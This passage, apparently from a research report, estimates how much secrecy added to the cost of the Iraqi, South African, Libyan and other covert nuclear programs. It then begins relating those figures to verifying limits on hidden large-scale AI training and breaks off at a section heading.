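Iraq's later purchases are better evidence of its priorities, because it bought centrifuge technology despite the risk of exposure. The Wisconsin Project reports that a former employee of a German company supplied design drawings and that another German, Karl-Heinz Schaab, provided a second design and sample rotors. Kay said that Iraq had bought or made enough parts for at least 10,000 centrifuges. A government that had avoided centrifuges mainly because an order might expose it would hardly have placed so many orders. A simpler explanation is that Iraq began with the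 method it thought it could master, since the 1981 study had judged centrifuges too difficult.

Calutrons were also poorly suited to keeping a plant hidden for long. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that once Tarmiya was running, foreign observers might well have detected its waste heat, which Iraq apparently planned to release into the Tigris. *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* made the same point.

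Based on the office's prices, a centrifuge plant scaled down from 300 kilograms a year to 15 would cost roughly $6–60 million before research, depending on *n*, compared with at least $200 million for calutrons. Choosing calutrons could therefore have added about $140–190 million per plant, though centrifuge research would have offset some of that. If inexperience or embargoes would have ruled out centrifuges anyway, none of the extra cost is due to secrecy.

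### Why Iraq built a second plant

Ash Sharqat is the largest item that may or may not count as spending on secrecy. Iraq might have built it to double its output, to have a backup if Tarmiya was bombed, or to have one if inspectors or foreign spies discovered Tarmiya.

There is fairly strong evidence that Iraq wanted the second plant for extra output. Iraq originally planned to equip both plants at once, whereas a plant meant only as a reserve could have received its calutrons later. Even if the second plant was a reserve, secrecy need not have been the reason for it. After Osirak, Iraqi officials had good reason to fear another air raid, which would have justified a reserve even for an openly declared program.

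Iraq used only its own builders at Ash Sharqat, which reduced the number of foreigners who knew that there were two plants and suggests that secrecy did matter. But copying the first plant's design, though it saved design work, made the second plant easier to recognize. American planes destroyed both sites after Iraqi workers drew attention to Tarmiya, and Davis and Kay noted that the two sites had identical buildings. A government that wanted its reserve plant to survive the discovery of the original would have done better to change the layout.

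If Iraq wanted twice the output of one plant and split it between two sites to hide it, secrecy added only the lost economy of scale to the cost. Under the usual rule, a plant's cost rises with its capacity raised to the power *n*. With *n* = 0.7, one double-sized plant would have cost 1.62 times as much as one of the smaller plants, while two smaller plants cost twice as much, so splitting the output added 38 percent of the price of one smaller plant. With *n* = 0.93, which suits a plant that grows by adding more machines, it added about 9 percent.

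| Reason for Ash Sharqat | Share of one plant's cost due to secrecy | If one plant cost $165 million | If one plant cost $2–3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| More output, on a site Iraq would have used anyway | None | $0 | $0 |
| Reserve against bombing | None | $0 | $0 |
| More output, split to avoid notice | 9–38% | $16–62 million | $0.2–1.1 billion |
| Reserve against discovery | 100% | $165 million | $2–3 billion |

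The last column overstates what Iraq spent, since Ash Sharqat was unfinished and had no calutrons installed. The lower price covers only buildings and services, which is closer to what existed in January 1991. The amount attributable to secrecy still ranges from nothing to $165 million, depending on what Iraqi planners intended, and the buildings are not enough evidence to determine that.

### How much the disguise cost

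Kay said that photo interpreters had dismissed a report of a possible nuclear site at Tarmiya because they saw no security fence, anti-aircraft guns or power lines. The site looked like one of the many industrial complexes around Baghdad. Iraq had made the surrounding area a military exclusion zone, which kept people away without a visible fence. It had also run the power supply underground because, according to Kay, someone had explained that photo interpreters look for power.

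The buried line is the clearest case of spending on secrecy, but its length is uncertain. Kay said in his 1993 talk that it was 25 kilometers long, but he and Davis had earlier written of a substation "several kilometers away". Assuming that burying the line cost $2 million a kilometer more than hanging it from pylons, 25 kilometers would have cost an extra $50 million, or 1 percent of $5 billion.

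Iraq saved money by leaving out fences and anti-aircraft guns. It also seems to have spent little to learn what satellites could see. According to Kay, it had obtained information about American satellites that an American spy had passed to the Soviet Union. The United States also shared intelligence with Iraq during the Iran–Iraq war, and Iraqi officials could work out from the material how the Americans had collected it.

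Other features are harder to classify. Massive air filters at Tarmiya would have trapped uranium dust that might have revealed the plant's purpose, but a plant built openly would also have needed filters to protect its workers and recover uranium. Tarmiya's power supply was much larger than an efficient plant would have needed. Davis and Kay described a 175-megawatt substation, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that a plant with a slightly larger output would need 10 to 15 megawatts. Iraq may have installed spare capacity or expected its machines to be inefficient. Secrecy does not explain the excess, because a plant that uses more power gives off more heat and is easier to find.

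Hiding from the IAEA seems to have cost Iraq little. Kay reported that after the attack on Osirak, a government task force considered whether Iraq should leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Saddam Hussein asked Jafar whether staying in would hinder the secret program, and Jafar said it would have no effect at all. Jafar told this story after the war, when he had reason to present himself as confident, but his answer is consistent with what inspectors could check when he gave it.

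### How much indirect purchasing cost

Iraq's suppliers did not necessarily charge more because the buyer was secret. Kay once argued to Jafar that Iraq owed its suppliers no loyalty, since they must have charged extra for the risk of exposure. Jafar responded with an invoice for maraging steel, with the supplier's name removed. Iraq had paid only a couple of cents per pound above the world price, although maraging steel was among the more strictly controlled materials. If Iraq had bought all of its roughly 100 tons at a markup of two cents per pound, it would have paid about $4,400 extra.

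One invoice is weak evidence about thousands of purchases, and Jafar chose which one to show. But it is a counterexample to the common assumption that secret buyers always pay a large premium.

Iraq disguised some purchases by ordering unfinished parts and completing them itself. Its State Electric Establishment ordered large iron magnet cores from Europe in a rough form designed to avoid suspicion, according to Davis and Kay, and Iraqi factories then machined them to their final shape. The cost of secrecy is how much more this cost than buying finished cores would have. It could be small, since the government wanted to develop its own engineering industry and might have done the machining in Iraq anyway.

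Deception sometimes saved money. The Office of Technology Assessment recounts how Iraq negotiated for a French chemical enrichment process, ostensibly to license it. Its negotiators reportedly pressed for ever more technical detail, then broke off the talks just before signing. Iraq obtained considerable design information without paying for a license. A buyer that openly wanted a bomb could not have done the same, so the saving should reduce the premium.

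The table brings these items together at the lower prices, which are closer to the known contracts.

| Item | What secrecy may explain | What else may explain it | Possible cost of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calutrons instead of centrifuges, one plant | Ordinary parts that attracted little notice | Inexperience, embargoes, cheap electricity | $0–190 million |
| Ash Sharqat | Reserve in case of discovery | More output, fear of bombing | $0–165 million |
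| Buried power line | Hiding the site's importance | Possibly protection from attack | Up to $50 million, at an assumed price |
| Markup on maraging steel | Hiding the buyer | Getting around export controls | A few thousand dollars |

The highest values add up to about $400 million. If the whole program cost $5 billion, secrecy raised its cost by about 9 percent. If the program cost only $1 billion, close to Albright's minimum for enrichment, the same $400 million is a 67 percent increase. Both percentages omit losses that nobody has itemized, such as repeated work and delay, but those losses would have to be very large for secrecy to have raised the cost anywhere near tenfold.

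### Political interference and weak management

The political scientist Jacques Hymans offers a different explanation for why Iraq spent so much and got so little. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that a nuclear weapons program's success depends largely on how well it is managed. Scientists and engineers work well when their superiors respect their professional judgment. A ruler who governs through personal loyalty and fear tends to override that judgment, set impossible deadlines and reward people for promising too much. On this view, money and foreign technology cannot rescue a badly led program, and may only let it waste more. Hymans treats Iraq as a leading example of such failure.

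Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Unclear Physics* (2016), compares Iraq with Libya and emphasizes state capacity. She argues that leaders who weaken state institutions to protect their own power also lose the means to plan a complicated program, check what their scientists tell them and correct failures. A dictator may therefore have much less control over his nuclear program than outsiders assume. She judges the result less harshly than Hymans does, and thinks Iraq came close to success while Libya did not.

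Several facts about Iraq support this explanation. Saddam Hussein's government had imprisoned Jafar before he took charge of the enrichment work, which would have shown his colleagues that disagreeing was dangerous. Iraq hired builders for Tarmiya only 15 months after a calutron first separated uranium, and decided to copy the plant before any production machine had run. By Hamza's account, managers made a few grams of highly enriched uranium to quiet their critics. The crash program of 1990 had a six-month deadline.

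Inspectors who met the Iraqi engineers were more impressed. Kay thought Iraq had defeated export controls through managerial skill, because its managers could buy components in three countries and assemble them at home. He also said that engineers from General Motors, which planned a truck plant in Iraq, had found local firms making computer-controlled machine tools and welding with electron beams. The engineers concluded that Iraq didn't need the training the company had hoped to sell. At Tarmiya, a computerized inventory system with bar codes generated orders for spare parts. Davis and Kay judged that Iraq had made its equipment "to the highest standards".

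These observations are compatible with the political argument. Competent engineers can build excellent machines for a plant that their government ordered too early. Kay joked that the program would have gone better if Iraq had locked up the physicists, who spent too much time looking for better methods. He admired the program's purchasing and manufacturing, while Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer are mainly concerned with how leaders choose goals and find out about problems.

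Bad management could explain much of the cost that the earlier calculation left for secrecy. If it doubled the cost of the program, the remaining factor in the middle case would fall from 2.4 to 1.2, a secrecy premium of 20 percent. Secrecy may have caused some of the bad management, but Saddam Hussein would have ruled much the same way if the program had been open. Most of the interference that Hymans describes therefore shouldn't be counted in the premium.

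The best test would be to compare the program with large civilian projects that the same government ran openly. If those projects also had rushed construction, false progress reports and duplicate plants, secrecy was probably not the main cause of these problems in the nuclear program; if they ran well, secrecy would be a more likely cause. The comparison would need the civilian projects' accounts, which are as scarce as the nuclear program's.

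### Whether the lack of a weapon proves waste

Iraq's failure to make a bomb does not by itself show that it wasted the billions it spent, although people often imply that it does. Its calutrons did produce very little. Based on the enrichment levels that the Wisconsin Project reports, their total output contained only about 67 grams of uranium-235, whereas Tarmiya's goal for a single year would have contained about 14 kilograms.

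War stopped Iraq's program before its production plant was complete, and a nuclear program spends most of its money before it has a weapon. The Office of Technology Assessment converted the Manhattan Project's cost to about $10 billion in 1992 dollars, which equals the top of Davis and Kay's range for Iraq. If the Manhattan Project had ended in June 1945, a month before the first test, it would also have spent an enormous amount without producing a proven bomb.

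How much of Iraq's spending was wasted therefore depends on how close it was to success, and estimates vary widely.

| Source | Estimate | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Davis and Kay | Enough material in 18–30 months | Mid-1992 to mid-1993, counting from January 1991 |
| FAS | First device with Iraqi-made uranium | Not before late 1992 |
| Albright | 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium from natural feed | Mid-1993 at the earliest, probably a year or two later |
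| Foreign weapon designers, as reported by the Office of Technology Assessment | Working bomb delayed by at least three years | 1994 or later |

The rate of construction at Tarmiya makes the earliest dates look optimistic. Iraq had been installing about one large calutron a month since January 1990. At that rate, the remaining 62 would have taken until early 1996. Iraq probably expected to go faster, since it was already assembling another 17. But the installed machines were performing badly. Davis and Kay reported that one calutron had reached about two-thirds of its intended beam current and was available 15 to 25 percent of the time, compared with a goal of 55 percent. It was therefore working at 18 to 30 percent of its design capacity.

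Iraq had other routes to a first bomb. The research-reactor fuel that it planned to seize contained about 41 kilograms of uranium-235, according to the Wisconsin Project, and by December 1990 Iraq had installed a plant from which it hoped to extract 26 kilograms of highly enriched uranium within two or three months. Some experts told the Office of Technology Assessment that a crash effort with this fuel could probably have produced a workable device in 6 to 24 months. That device would have used mostly imported material and owed little to the calutron plants. Because a bomb could have come from the reactor fuel, whether Iraq got one does not show whether the money it spent on calutrons was well spent.

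Assessments of Iraq's bomb design also differ. The Wisconsin Project says inspectors found that Iraq had developed a successful design and lacked only the material. The Office of Technology Assessment thought Iraq had overcome some, but certainly not all, of the obstacles to a workable device. Weapon design costs much less than enrichment, so this disagreement affects estimates of the bomb's likely date more than estimates of the money at risk.

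Iraq's failure can raise the premium only if secrecy caused it. Iraq lost its plants because it invaded Kuwait and then lost a war, not because someone discovered Tarmiya. Kay said that a pilot first bombed the site with ordnance left over from another mission, and that its importance became clear only when Iraqi crews rushed to remove equipment. Secrecy could still have contributed to the failure if it delayed the program, since a faster program might have produced a bomb before the invasion in August 1990. No available record shows how many years, if any, Iraq lost by hiding the program.

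Iraq's failure to finish its program also distorts the multiplier. The $200 million baseline covers a program through its first weapon, while the Iraqi total covers one that ended before that point. At an average of $0.5–1 billion a year, another two to three years would have added $1–3 billion and raised Davis and Kay's range to $6–13 billion, or 30 to 65 times the baseline. Counting half-built plants at full value inflates the multiplier, possibly by as much as the missing years lower it.

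## What other covert programs cost

Iraq's program ended in a war without producing a weapon, and there are no published accounts, so it is a poor guide to what secrecy costs a state that succeeds. South Africa completed six bombs. After dismantling them, it let IAEA inspectors examine what remained and published an official total for the program's cost.

### South Africa's official figure

Waldo Stumpf ran South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling of the country's nuclear weapons program. Stumpf (1995) put the program's cost at less than 680 million rand over ten years, or about $200 million at the exchange rate at the time. He thought the huge Iraqi program might give the impression that expense alone would stop most countries from building nuclear weapons, and he offered South Africa as proof that it would not.

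His figure matches the Office of Technology Assessment's $200 million figure for a minimal program, and the two programs were similar in size. *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994), a report from David Albright's research institute, ISIS, estimated that South Africa's pilot enrichment plant, the Y-Plant, could have made roughly enough uranium for one bomb a year.

But the match depends on the exchange rate. A rand was worth more than a dollar in 1980, about 40 cents in 1989 and less than 30 cents in 1995. Horton's *Out of (South) Africa* (1999) converted the same 680 million rand to $500 million. If South Africa spent the money evenly from 1980 to 1989, converting each year's spending at that year's average rate gives about $480 million, or $690 million in 1992 dollars. Stumpf's conversion comes to $184 million in 1992 dollars. He did not say whether he had adjusted the total to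 1995 prices, in which case the lower figure is right, or added up what the government had paid each year, in which case the higher one is closer.

Horton also reported a rival estimate of about 7 billion rand, based on the nearly 1 billion rand a year that the AEC received at the program's peak. But the AEC also did a great deal of civilian work, including running a research reactor, making fuel for the Koeberg power station and building a second enrichment plant with at least 15 times the capacity of the first. The estimates differ tenfold mostly because of how much of this work each counts as weapons spending, the same problem that made French military spending so uncertain.

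No outsider can now audit either number, because the government destroyed nearly all the program's files, but the cost of the weapons work can be partly checked. ISIS puts the annual operating budget for that work at about 10 million rand in the early 1980s and 20–25 million at the end. If it rose steadily, the total over ten years was about 160 million rand. New buildings added 36 million, which leaves about 480 million, or 70 percent of Stumpf's total, for enrichment and everything else. That share is plausible, since fissile material accounted for about four-fifths of the cost of the Office of Technology Assessment's small plutonium program.

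### What secrecy added in South Africa

South Africa publicly announced its enrichment plant, the Y-Plant, in 1970. Enrichment research had begun secretly in a small warehouse in Pretoria, but as more people learned of it, the government concluded that it could not keep the work secret. It described the plant as commercial and kept inspectors out by claiming to protect industrial secrets. It could legally refuse inspections because it did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1991. The plant, the most expensive part of the program, therefore needed a cover story but no disguised buildings or buried power lines.

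The second enrichment plant, the Z-Plant, helps separate the effects of secrecy from those of a difficult technology. The same organization built it to make reactor fuel, using a slightly more efficient version of the same process. *South Africa's nuclear weapons programme* (Enger, 2008) reports that the Z-Plant averaged half its design capacity between 1988 and 1993 and closed in 1995 because it could not compete with foreign suppliers. The Y-Plant also fell short of its design output, but because the civilian plant did too, the process is a better explanation for the shortfall than secrecy. Comparing the two plants' construction costs would be a better test, but it would require a separate cost figure for the Y-Plant.

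Secrecy affected the weapons workshops much more. In 1980 Armscor, the state arms company, built a facility called Circle deep inside its vehicle testing site. A sign at the turn-off read only "Workshop". An earth bank hid the building from a nearby road, and the vents for relieving pressure from an accidental explosion looked like ordinary ventilation ducts. These measures cannot have cost much. Others cost nothing, such as moving uranium at night or keeping communications equipment off the roof. Armscor once posted soldiers along the road during shipments, but withdrew them because they made local people curious.

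Secrecy probably cost the program more through delay than through disguise. Armscor told ISIS that because secrecy forced Circle to make many items itself, refining and requalifying the design took several years. Armscor built its first bomb in April 1982 but did not complete one that met all its standards until August 1987. If secrecy caused two years of that delay, keeping the staff and workshops going for those years cost 20–50 million rand, or 3–7 percent of Stumpf's total. The rest of the delay came from Armscor's strict safety standards and from technical problems, such as difficulty plating the uranium parts. Faster design work might not have produced more bombs, because Stumpf said that production kept pace with the supply of enriched uranium.

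The 36 million rand for new buildings was also partly connected to secrecy. Only people who worked on the program could enter Circle. Armscor designed the new complex, Advena, so that it could receive visitors without revealing what it did. But the staff had tripled and Armscor wanted to develop more advanced weapons, so it would have needed more space in any case.

Even if secrecy caused the whole cost of the new buildings and two years of delay, it added at most 86 million rand to the program's total of 680 million. An open program would then have cost 594 million rand, making the premium for secrecy about 14 percent.

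Staff numbers allow a higher estimate for labor alone. About 100 people worked at Circle in the early 1980s, about 40 of them directly on weapons and the rest in administration, support and security. If an open program could have done without the administrative, support and security staff, secrecy raised the labor needed by 150 percent. That is an upper limit, because any factory that stores bomb material needs guards and managers. By 1989 about half of the 300 staff worked directly on weapons, which lowers the limit to 100 percent.

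### A bomb that used twice as much uranium

Secrecy may have had its largest effect on South Africa's program through the design of the bomb. Armscor's weapons fired one piece of highly enriched uranium into another along a gun barrel. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that a state could trust such a design without a nuclear test, or even a test with conventional explosives. An implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze the core, needs much less uranium but more testing. Each South African bomb contained about 55 kilograms of uranium, and preliminary estimates cited by ISIS suggest that the uranium for seven of them could have made 14 implosion bombs.

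Enger attributes the choice to Armscor's lack of opportunity to carry out a test. If secrecy ruled out testing, it doubled the uranium each bomb required, and an open program could have made the same number of bombs with half the enrichment. Under the scaling rule, with *n* between 0.7 and 0.93, that would have saved roughly 185–230 million of the 480 million rand left for enrichment and other work. The premium would then be 37 to 50 percent, before subtracting what an open program would have spent on developing implosion.

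South Africa had other reasons to prefer the gun design. Horton lists several, including that it needed no plutonium and that workers could store it safely in separate sections. He mentions that it needed no testing, but only as a possible additional incentive.

The cost of hiding an implosion test also casts doubt on secrecy as the main reason for not choosing implosion. An Armscor official told ISIS that the company would have had to test the explosives around a natural uranium core, which would have spread contamination and risked detection. A closed arena big enough to contain the blast would have cost about 12 million rand. The official called this considerable and perhaps prohibitive, since it was around half a year's operating budget, but it was small compared with the 185 million rand for enrichment. If secrecy had been the only obstacle, paying for the arena would have made sense.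 However, ISIS thought Armscor might have needed a full nuclear test, which no arena could have hidden, to make an implosion bomb as safe and reliable as it wanted.

South Africa had already lost one chance to test. In the 1970s it drilled two deep shafts in the Kalahari Desert and made little effort to hide the work. Enger thinks it could have buried or covered the equipment, but that this would have been expensive and officials probably thought discovery was unlikely. A Soviet satellite spotted the site in 1977, and pressure from several governments forced South Africa to abandon it. The lost investment was an exposure penalty, which a state can incur by saving money on concealment.

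When South Africa inspected the shafts again in the late 1980s, it put up a large shed, held target practice nearby as cover and removed the pumped-out water in containers. Some of its officials believe that foreign intelligence noticed anyway. Enger cites a partly declassified CIA report from 1984 that already shows thorough knowledge of the program. South Africa's secrecy cost little but was incomplete. It concealed the workshops and the number of bombs much better than the intention to build them.

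### Pakistan and Libya

Pakistan began its centrifuge program in the mid-1970s with designs that A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist, had taken from the Netherlands. It could probably build a bomb by the mid-1980s and tested several in 1998. Its government has never published audited accounts for the program, so no total is reliable enough to compare with South Africa's. An analog estimate of the enrichment plant would leave out the cost of secrecy, as Smith's estimate for Israel did.

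Khan later ran a network that sold the technology to other countries, and Libya was its largest known customer. Press reports, citing American officials, put Libya's purchases at about $100 million, or $76 million in 1992 dollars. Libya ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges but had assembled only small test groups of an older type when it gave up the program in December 2003.

| Program | Cost in 1992 dollars | Type of figure | Staff | Duration | Output |
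|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, Stumpf's total | $184–690 million, depending on the exchange rate | Official | 100–300 at a time on weapons, enrichment not counted | About 10 years | Six bombs |
| South Africa, estimate reported by Horton | $1.9–7.1 billion, depending on the exchange rate | Reconstructed from the AEC's whole budget | No count on the same basis | About 10 years | Six bombs and civilian work |
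| Pakistan | No reliable total | None | No reliable count | About 10 years to a probable first bomb | Tested bombs in 1998 |
| Libya, purchases from the Khan network | About $76 million | Press | No reliable count | Late 1990s to 2003 | None |
| Iraq, Davis and Kay | $5–10 billion | Reconstructed | 27,000 | 1981–91 | None |

Stumpf's total for South Africa is 0.9 to 3.5 times the cost of the minimal program, while Davis and Kay's estimate for Iraq is 25 to 50 times that cost. South Africa's program was therefore much cheaper than Iraq's even at the least favorable exchange rate, although it too worked in secret, faced embargoes and had to develop its own enrichment process.

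Restraint accounted for much of the difference. South Africa dropped an early plutonium project in 1969, partly because it was taking resources from enrichment, whereas Iraq pursued at least five enrichment methods. In 1985 President P. W. Botha limited the arsenal to seven bombs after realizing that costs could rise sharply. South Africa also mined its own uranium. Unlike Iraq, it did not have to leave an enrichment plant out of a declaration to the IAEA, although Jafar's answer to Saddam Hussein suggests that this cost Iraq little.

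Libya spent far less than Iraq and achieved less. Its total covers goods bought abroad but leaves out buildings, salaries and the years of operation that a working plant would have needed. Because Libya abandoned its program, the low total does not show that secrecy was cheap.

### Why Iran's totals are so large

Published costs for Iran's nuclear program are much higher than any in the table, because most of them measure something other than spending on the program. In a 2013 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour put the cost at well over $100 billion in lost oil revenue and foreign investment. Dividing that by the minimal program's $200 million cost would give a multiplier above 500, but Iran lost this money to sanctions that other governments imposed after discovering its enrichment work, and did not spend it on centrifuges or on hiding them.

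These losses have grown since. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September. Including these events will raise the estimate further, but it won't help measure the cost of hiding the plant at Fordow, which Iran built inside a mountain and kept secret until 2009. To estimate that cost, an analyst would need the cost of the tunnels and some idea of how deep Iran would have dug if it had feared only bombing.

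Iran also spent money on declared civilian projects, such as the power reactor at Bushehr. Those costs are relevant to whether its nuclear policy was worthwhile, but they are not part of the concealment premium.

### What middlemen charged

Outsiders can observe the procurement markup more directly than any other part of the premium, but they have few invoices to compare with market prices. The clearest is still the maraging steel invoice that Jafar showed Kay, which had a tiny markup.

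Libya's purchases allow a rougher comparison. The 10,000 centrifuges it ordered would have nearly matched the output of the centrifuge plant that the Office of Technology Assessment estimated at $100–500 million, and Libya reportedly paid the equivalent of $76 million. This makes an enormous markup by Khan's network unlikely, but it cannot show that the price was fair, because Libya's payments did not cover buildings and it never received most of the machines. The network already had the designs and contacts, and could spread the cost of developing them over several customers.

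South Africa's purchases show why a markup, even when known, may have little to do with secrecy. According to ISIS, South Africa set up clandestine purchasing networks in Europe and the United States after other countries imposed sanctions on it. Most of the machine tools and furnaces it bought for the bomb program were not on nuclear control lists. Selling them to South Africa still broke the sanctions against apartheid, so an openly declared weapons program would have needed the same smugglers.

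To isolate the cost of secrecy, an analyst needs three prices for the same item. Suppose a valve normally costs $100, a South African civilian buyer has to pay $130 because of sanctions, and the weapons program pays $135 because it also hides what the valve is for. The program pays $35 more than the normal price, but only $5 of that is due to secrecy. An analyst who compared only the program's price with the normal one would attribute all $35 to secrecy, seven times the actual amount.

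Some costs of buying secretly do not appear as a markup. Horton reports that South Africa bought sensitive goods in small quantities from many suppliers, which would have meant losing bulk discounts and handling more paperwork. When it could not buy a seal for the compressors in the Y-Plant, its engineers had to develop one. The cost would appear in the accounts as research, and it was due to the embargo rather than secrecy unless South Africa had avoided ordering the seal for fear of attracting attention.

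Prices from this period may also be too low to use for later programs. After the Gulf War, the 27 countries of the Nuclear Suppliers Group extended their export controls to many goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. A buyer who could once have ordered such goods openly might now need a false customer or a middleman.

### Why centrifuges should be cheaper to hide

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a specialist in enrichment technology, draws on the history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries to argue that a state may hardly need the black market. Captured German and Austrian engineers helped develop a simple type of centrifuge in the Soviet Union after the Second World War. One of them, Gernot Zippe, rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia at the end of the 1950s with modest resources, and small teams in other countries then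 built their own. Kemp concludes that many states could now make such machines in ordinary workshops, without importing the specialized parts that export controls cover.

If he is right, a hidden centrifuge program could, unlike Iraq's, pay little to middlemen and have few foreign suppliers who might expose it. It would also employ far fewer people. Judging by the Office of Technology Assessment's power figures, the plant would be much easier to hide than a calutron plant. Simple centrifuges enrich less uranium than advanced ones, but even a plant with twice as many machines would use much less power than a calutron plant.

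A state with a civilian nuclear industry could make the hidden plant smaller still by starting with low-enriched reactor fuel instead of natural uranium. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that this can more than double a plant's output of weapon-grade uranium. But a treaty member would have to take the fuel from material under safeguards, which would raise the risk of detection through nuclear material accounting even as the smaller plant became harder to detect.

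The programs in the table do not fit Kemp's argument easily. Pakistan started with stolen designs and bought parts abroad, Libya tried to buy nearly everything, and Iraq's centrifuge group depended heavily on German experts. South Africa developed its own process, but took more than ten years to get from its first enrichment experiments to its first bomb. Kemp could answer that these states chose harder routes than they needed to. South Africa invented a process when it could have copied a known one, and buyers of advanced machines had to master a more demanding technology.

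Running a thousand centrifuges together for years is also a different task from building one good one. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer would expect a badly governed state to struggle to run them, however simple the machines were. Kemp's argument is therefore strongest for states with competent engineers and managers, which could also have built an open plant fairly cheaply. Hiding a centrifuge plant should cost such a state much less than Iraq's calutrons suggest.

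### How often hiding worked

A cheap program may still be a bad bargain if it gets caught. Narang's *Seeking the Bomb*, which compares nuclear strategies, is the best-known evidence on how often hiding works. It classes the Soviet Union, France and China as sprinters and Israel, Pakistan and North Korea as sheltered, and all six got the bomb. Of the hiders it discusses, South Africa succeeded, while Iraq, Taiwan, Libya and Syria failed.

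In these cases, hidden programs succeeded one time in five and the others six times in six. At those rates, a hidden program costs five times as much per success as an open one with the same budget, an adjusted premium of 400 percent. That is far more than any cost of secrecy found in South Africa's accounts.

The calculation assumes that the hiders would always have succeeded in the open, which is hard to believe. In Narang's account they were already weaker states, and Libya would still have lacked France's industry if it had announced its plans. If weaker industry and management had limited the hiders' chance of success to 40 percent in an open program without interference, the premium would fall to 100 percent. The sample is also very small. With one success in five cases, the usual 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.5 to 72 percent.

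The categories also obscure the fact that sheltered programs used secrecy. Israel disguised the purpose of Dimona, and Pakistan hid much of its work even while the United States, which needed its help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, overlooked the program. Concealment still burdens a sheltered state, though perhaps less than it would if the state's protector were determined to stop the program. The difference in success rates therefore reflects political protection at least as much as secrecy.

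The failures also had different causes. Discovery ended the programs in Taiwan and Syria. Taiwan stopped under American pressure in 1988, after a senior nuclear scientist had been passing information to the CIA, and Israel destroyed Syria's reactor. Iraq lost its plants in a war it started for other reasons. Counting all three as failures to stay hidden overstates the risk from secrecy itself.

### Programs missing from the record

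Analysts know what a secret program cost only if someone opens its records or buildings. South Africa disclosed its program voluntarily, Libya gave its up in a deal with the United States and Britain, and Iraq had to open its program after losing a war. A small program that its government quietly abandoned would have left much less evidence.

Averaging only the known programs can bias the result even if every published figure is correct. Suppose ten states ran $200 million programs and ten others ran $5 billion programs. If outsiders learned of two of the small programs and nine of the large ones, the average cost of the known programs would be about $4.1 billion, while the true average would be $2.6 billion. The size of this bias in the real record is unknown, but it probably makes covert programs look more expensive than they are, because large sites and purchases are easier to notice.

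Other biases lower the estimates. Libya's program looks cheap because it stopped early. Officials who describe a former program may also prefer a modest figure, and Stumpf was speaking for a government that wanted to show it had acted with restraint. His total is still the best available for a covert program that produced bombs. It shows that secrecy does not have to push spending into the billions, although his country had its own uranium and an enrichment plant that it could announce and did not have to open to inspectors.

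## Applying the nuclear figures to hidden AI training

Iraq and South Africa had to build plants to make their bomb material, whereas a developer of a large AI model can buy its main input, specialized chips, from a manufacturer. During training, thousands of these chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. Researchers measure the amount of calculation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP) and often count chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip.

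### What a large training run needs

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI cluster in March 2025, at $7 billion. The cluster needed about 300 megawatts, more than the heat given off by a reactor that makes plutonium for ten bombs a year. Newer sites are larger. OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, will cost $32 billion and take a few thousand construction workers around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A training run also needs technicians close to the machines. Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training one model on 16,384 chips (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

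Developers normally keep all the chips for a training run together because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data. Distributed training divides the work among sites linked by slower connections. Each site or group of sites trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites periodically average their changes. Companies may need to train this way because no single location has enough electricity. Distributed training also makes each site less conspicuous, which worries people who study limits on AI. The largest decentralized run so far reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

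### What AI researchers have taken from the nuclear record

The main lessons AI researchers have drawn from nuclear history concern inspection. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed nonproliferation treaties, American–Russian arms limits and nuclear test bans. The strongest inspection system for each kind of agreement had no known major failures, but an earlier nonproliferation system had repeatedly missed undeclared plants. Baker concluded that, with substantial preparation, checking compliance with rules on large-scale AI training would be no harder than tasks states had already managed in nuclear arms control. Governments would need a way to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and an initial, incomplete inspection system they could strengthen later.

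Baker also roughly estimated that inspecting data centers would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. These estimates cover only the cost of checking compliance and don't include the cost of cheating.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared compute with uranium. Both require large investments and have safe and harmful uses, and engineers can measure the quality of both, by operations per watt for chips and by enrichment level for uranium. These similarities help explain why a regulator might track chips the way the IAEA tracks uranium, but they do not imply that hiding chips and hiding uranium would cost similar amounts.

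Scher was more cautious about the comparison in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which lists 28 ways to check for prohibited AI research, several of them borrowed from efforts to find secret weapons programs. Scher considered AI research harder to detect than those programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. About half of the technical improvements behind two well-known models needed less computing capacity than eight H100s, though testing ideas at full scale takes far more.

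Small-scale AI research therefore resembles weapon design, and hiding it may add almost nothing to its cost. A large training run is more like the plants that produce bomb material, and hiding it could be expensive.

Work on verification has mostly treated that expense as a clue to covert projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggested that such projects might leave a substantial money trail. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) expected that building a cluster on the seabed would add large costs and delays, but gave no figure.

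No published study appears to convert the cost of secret nuclear programs into an estimate for hidden AI training, so the calculations below are only illustrations based on published inputs. An analyst could apply the nuclear figures to AI in three ways: multiply an AI budget by Iraq's total multiplier, keep only the list of cost types and estimate each one from AI data, or start with a wide range from the nuclear cases and narrow it using AI evidence.

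### Multiplying by Iraq's total

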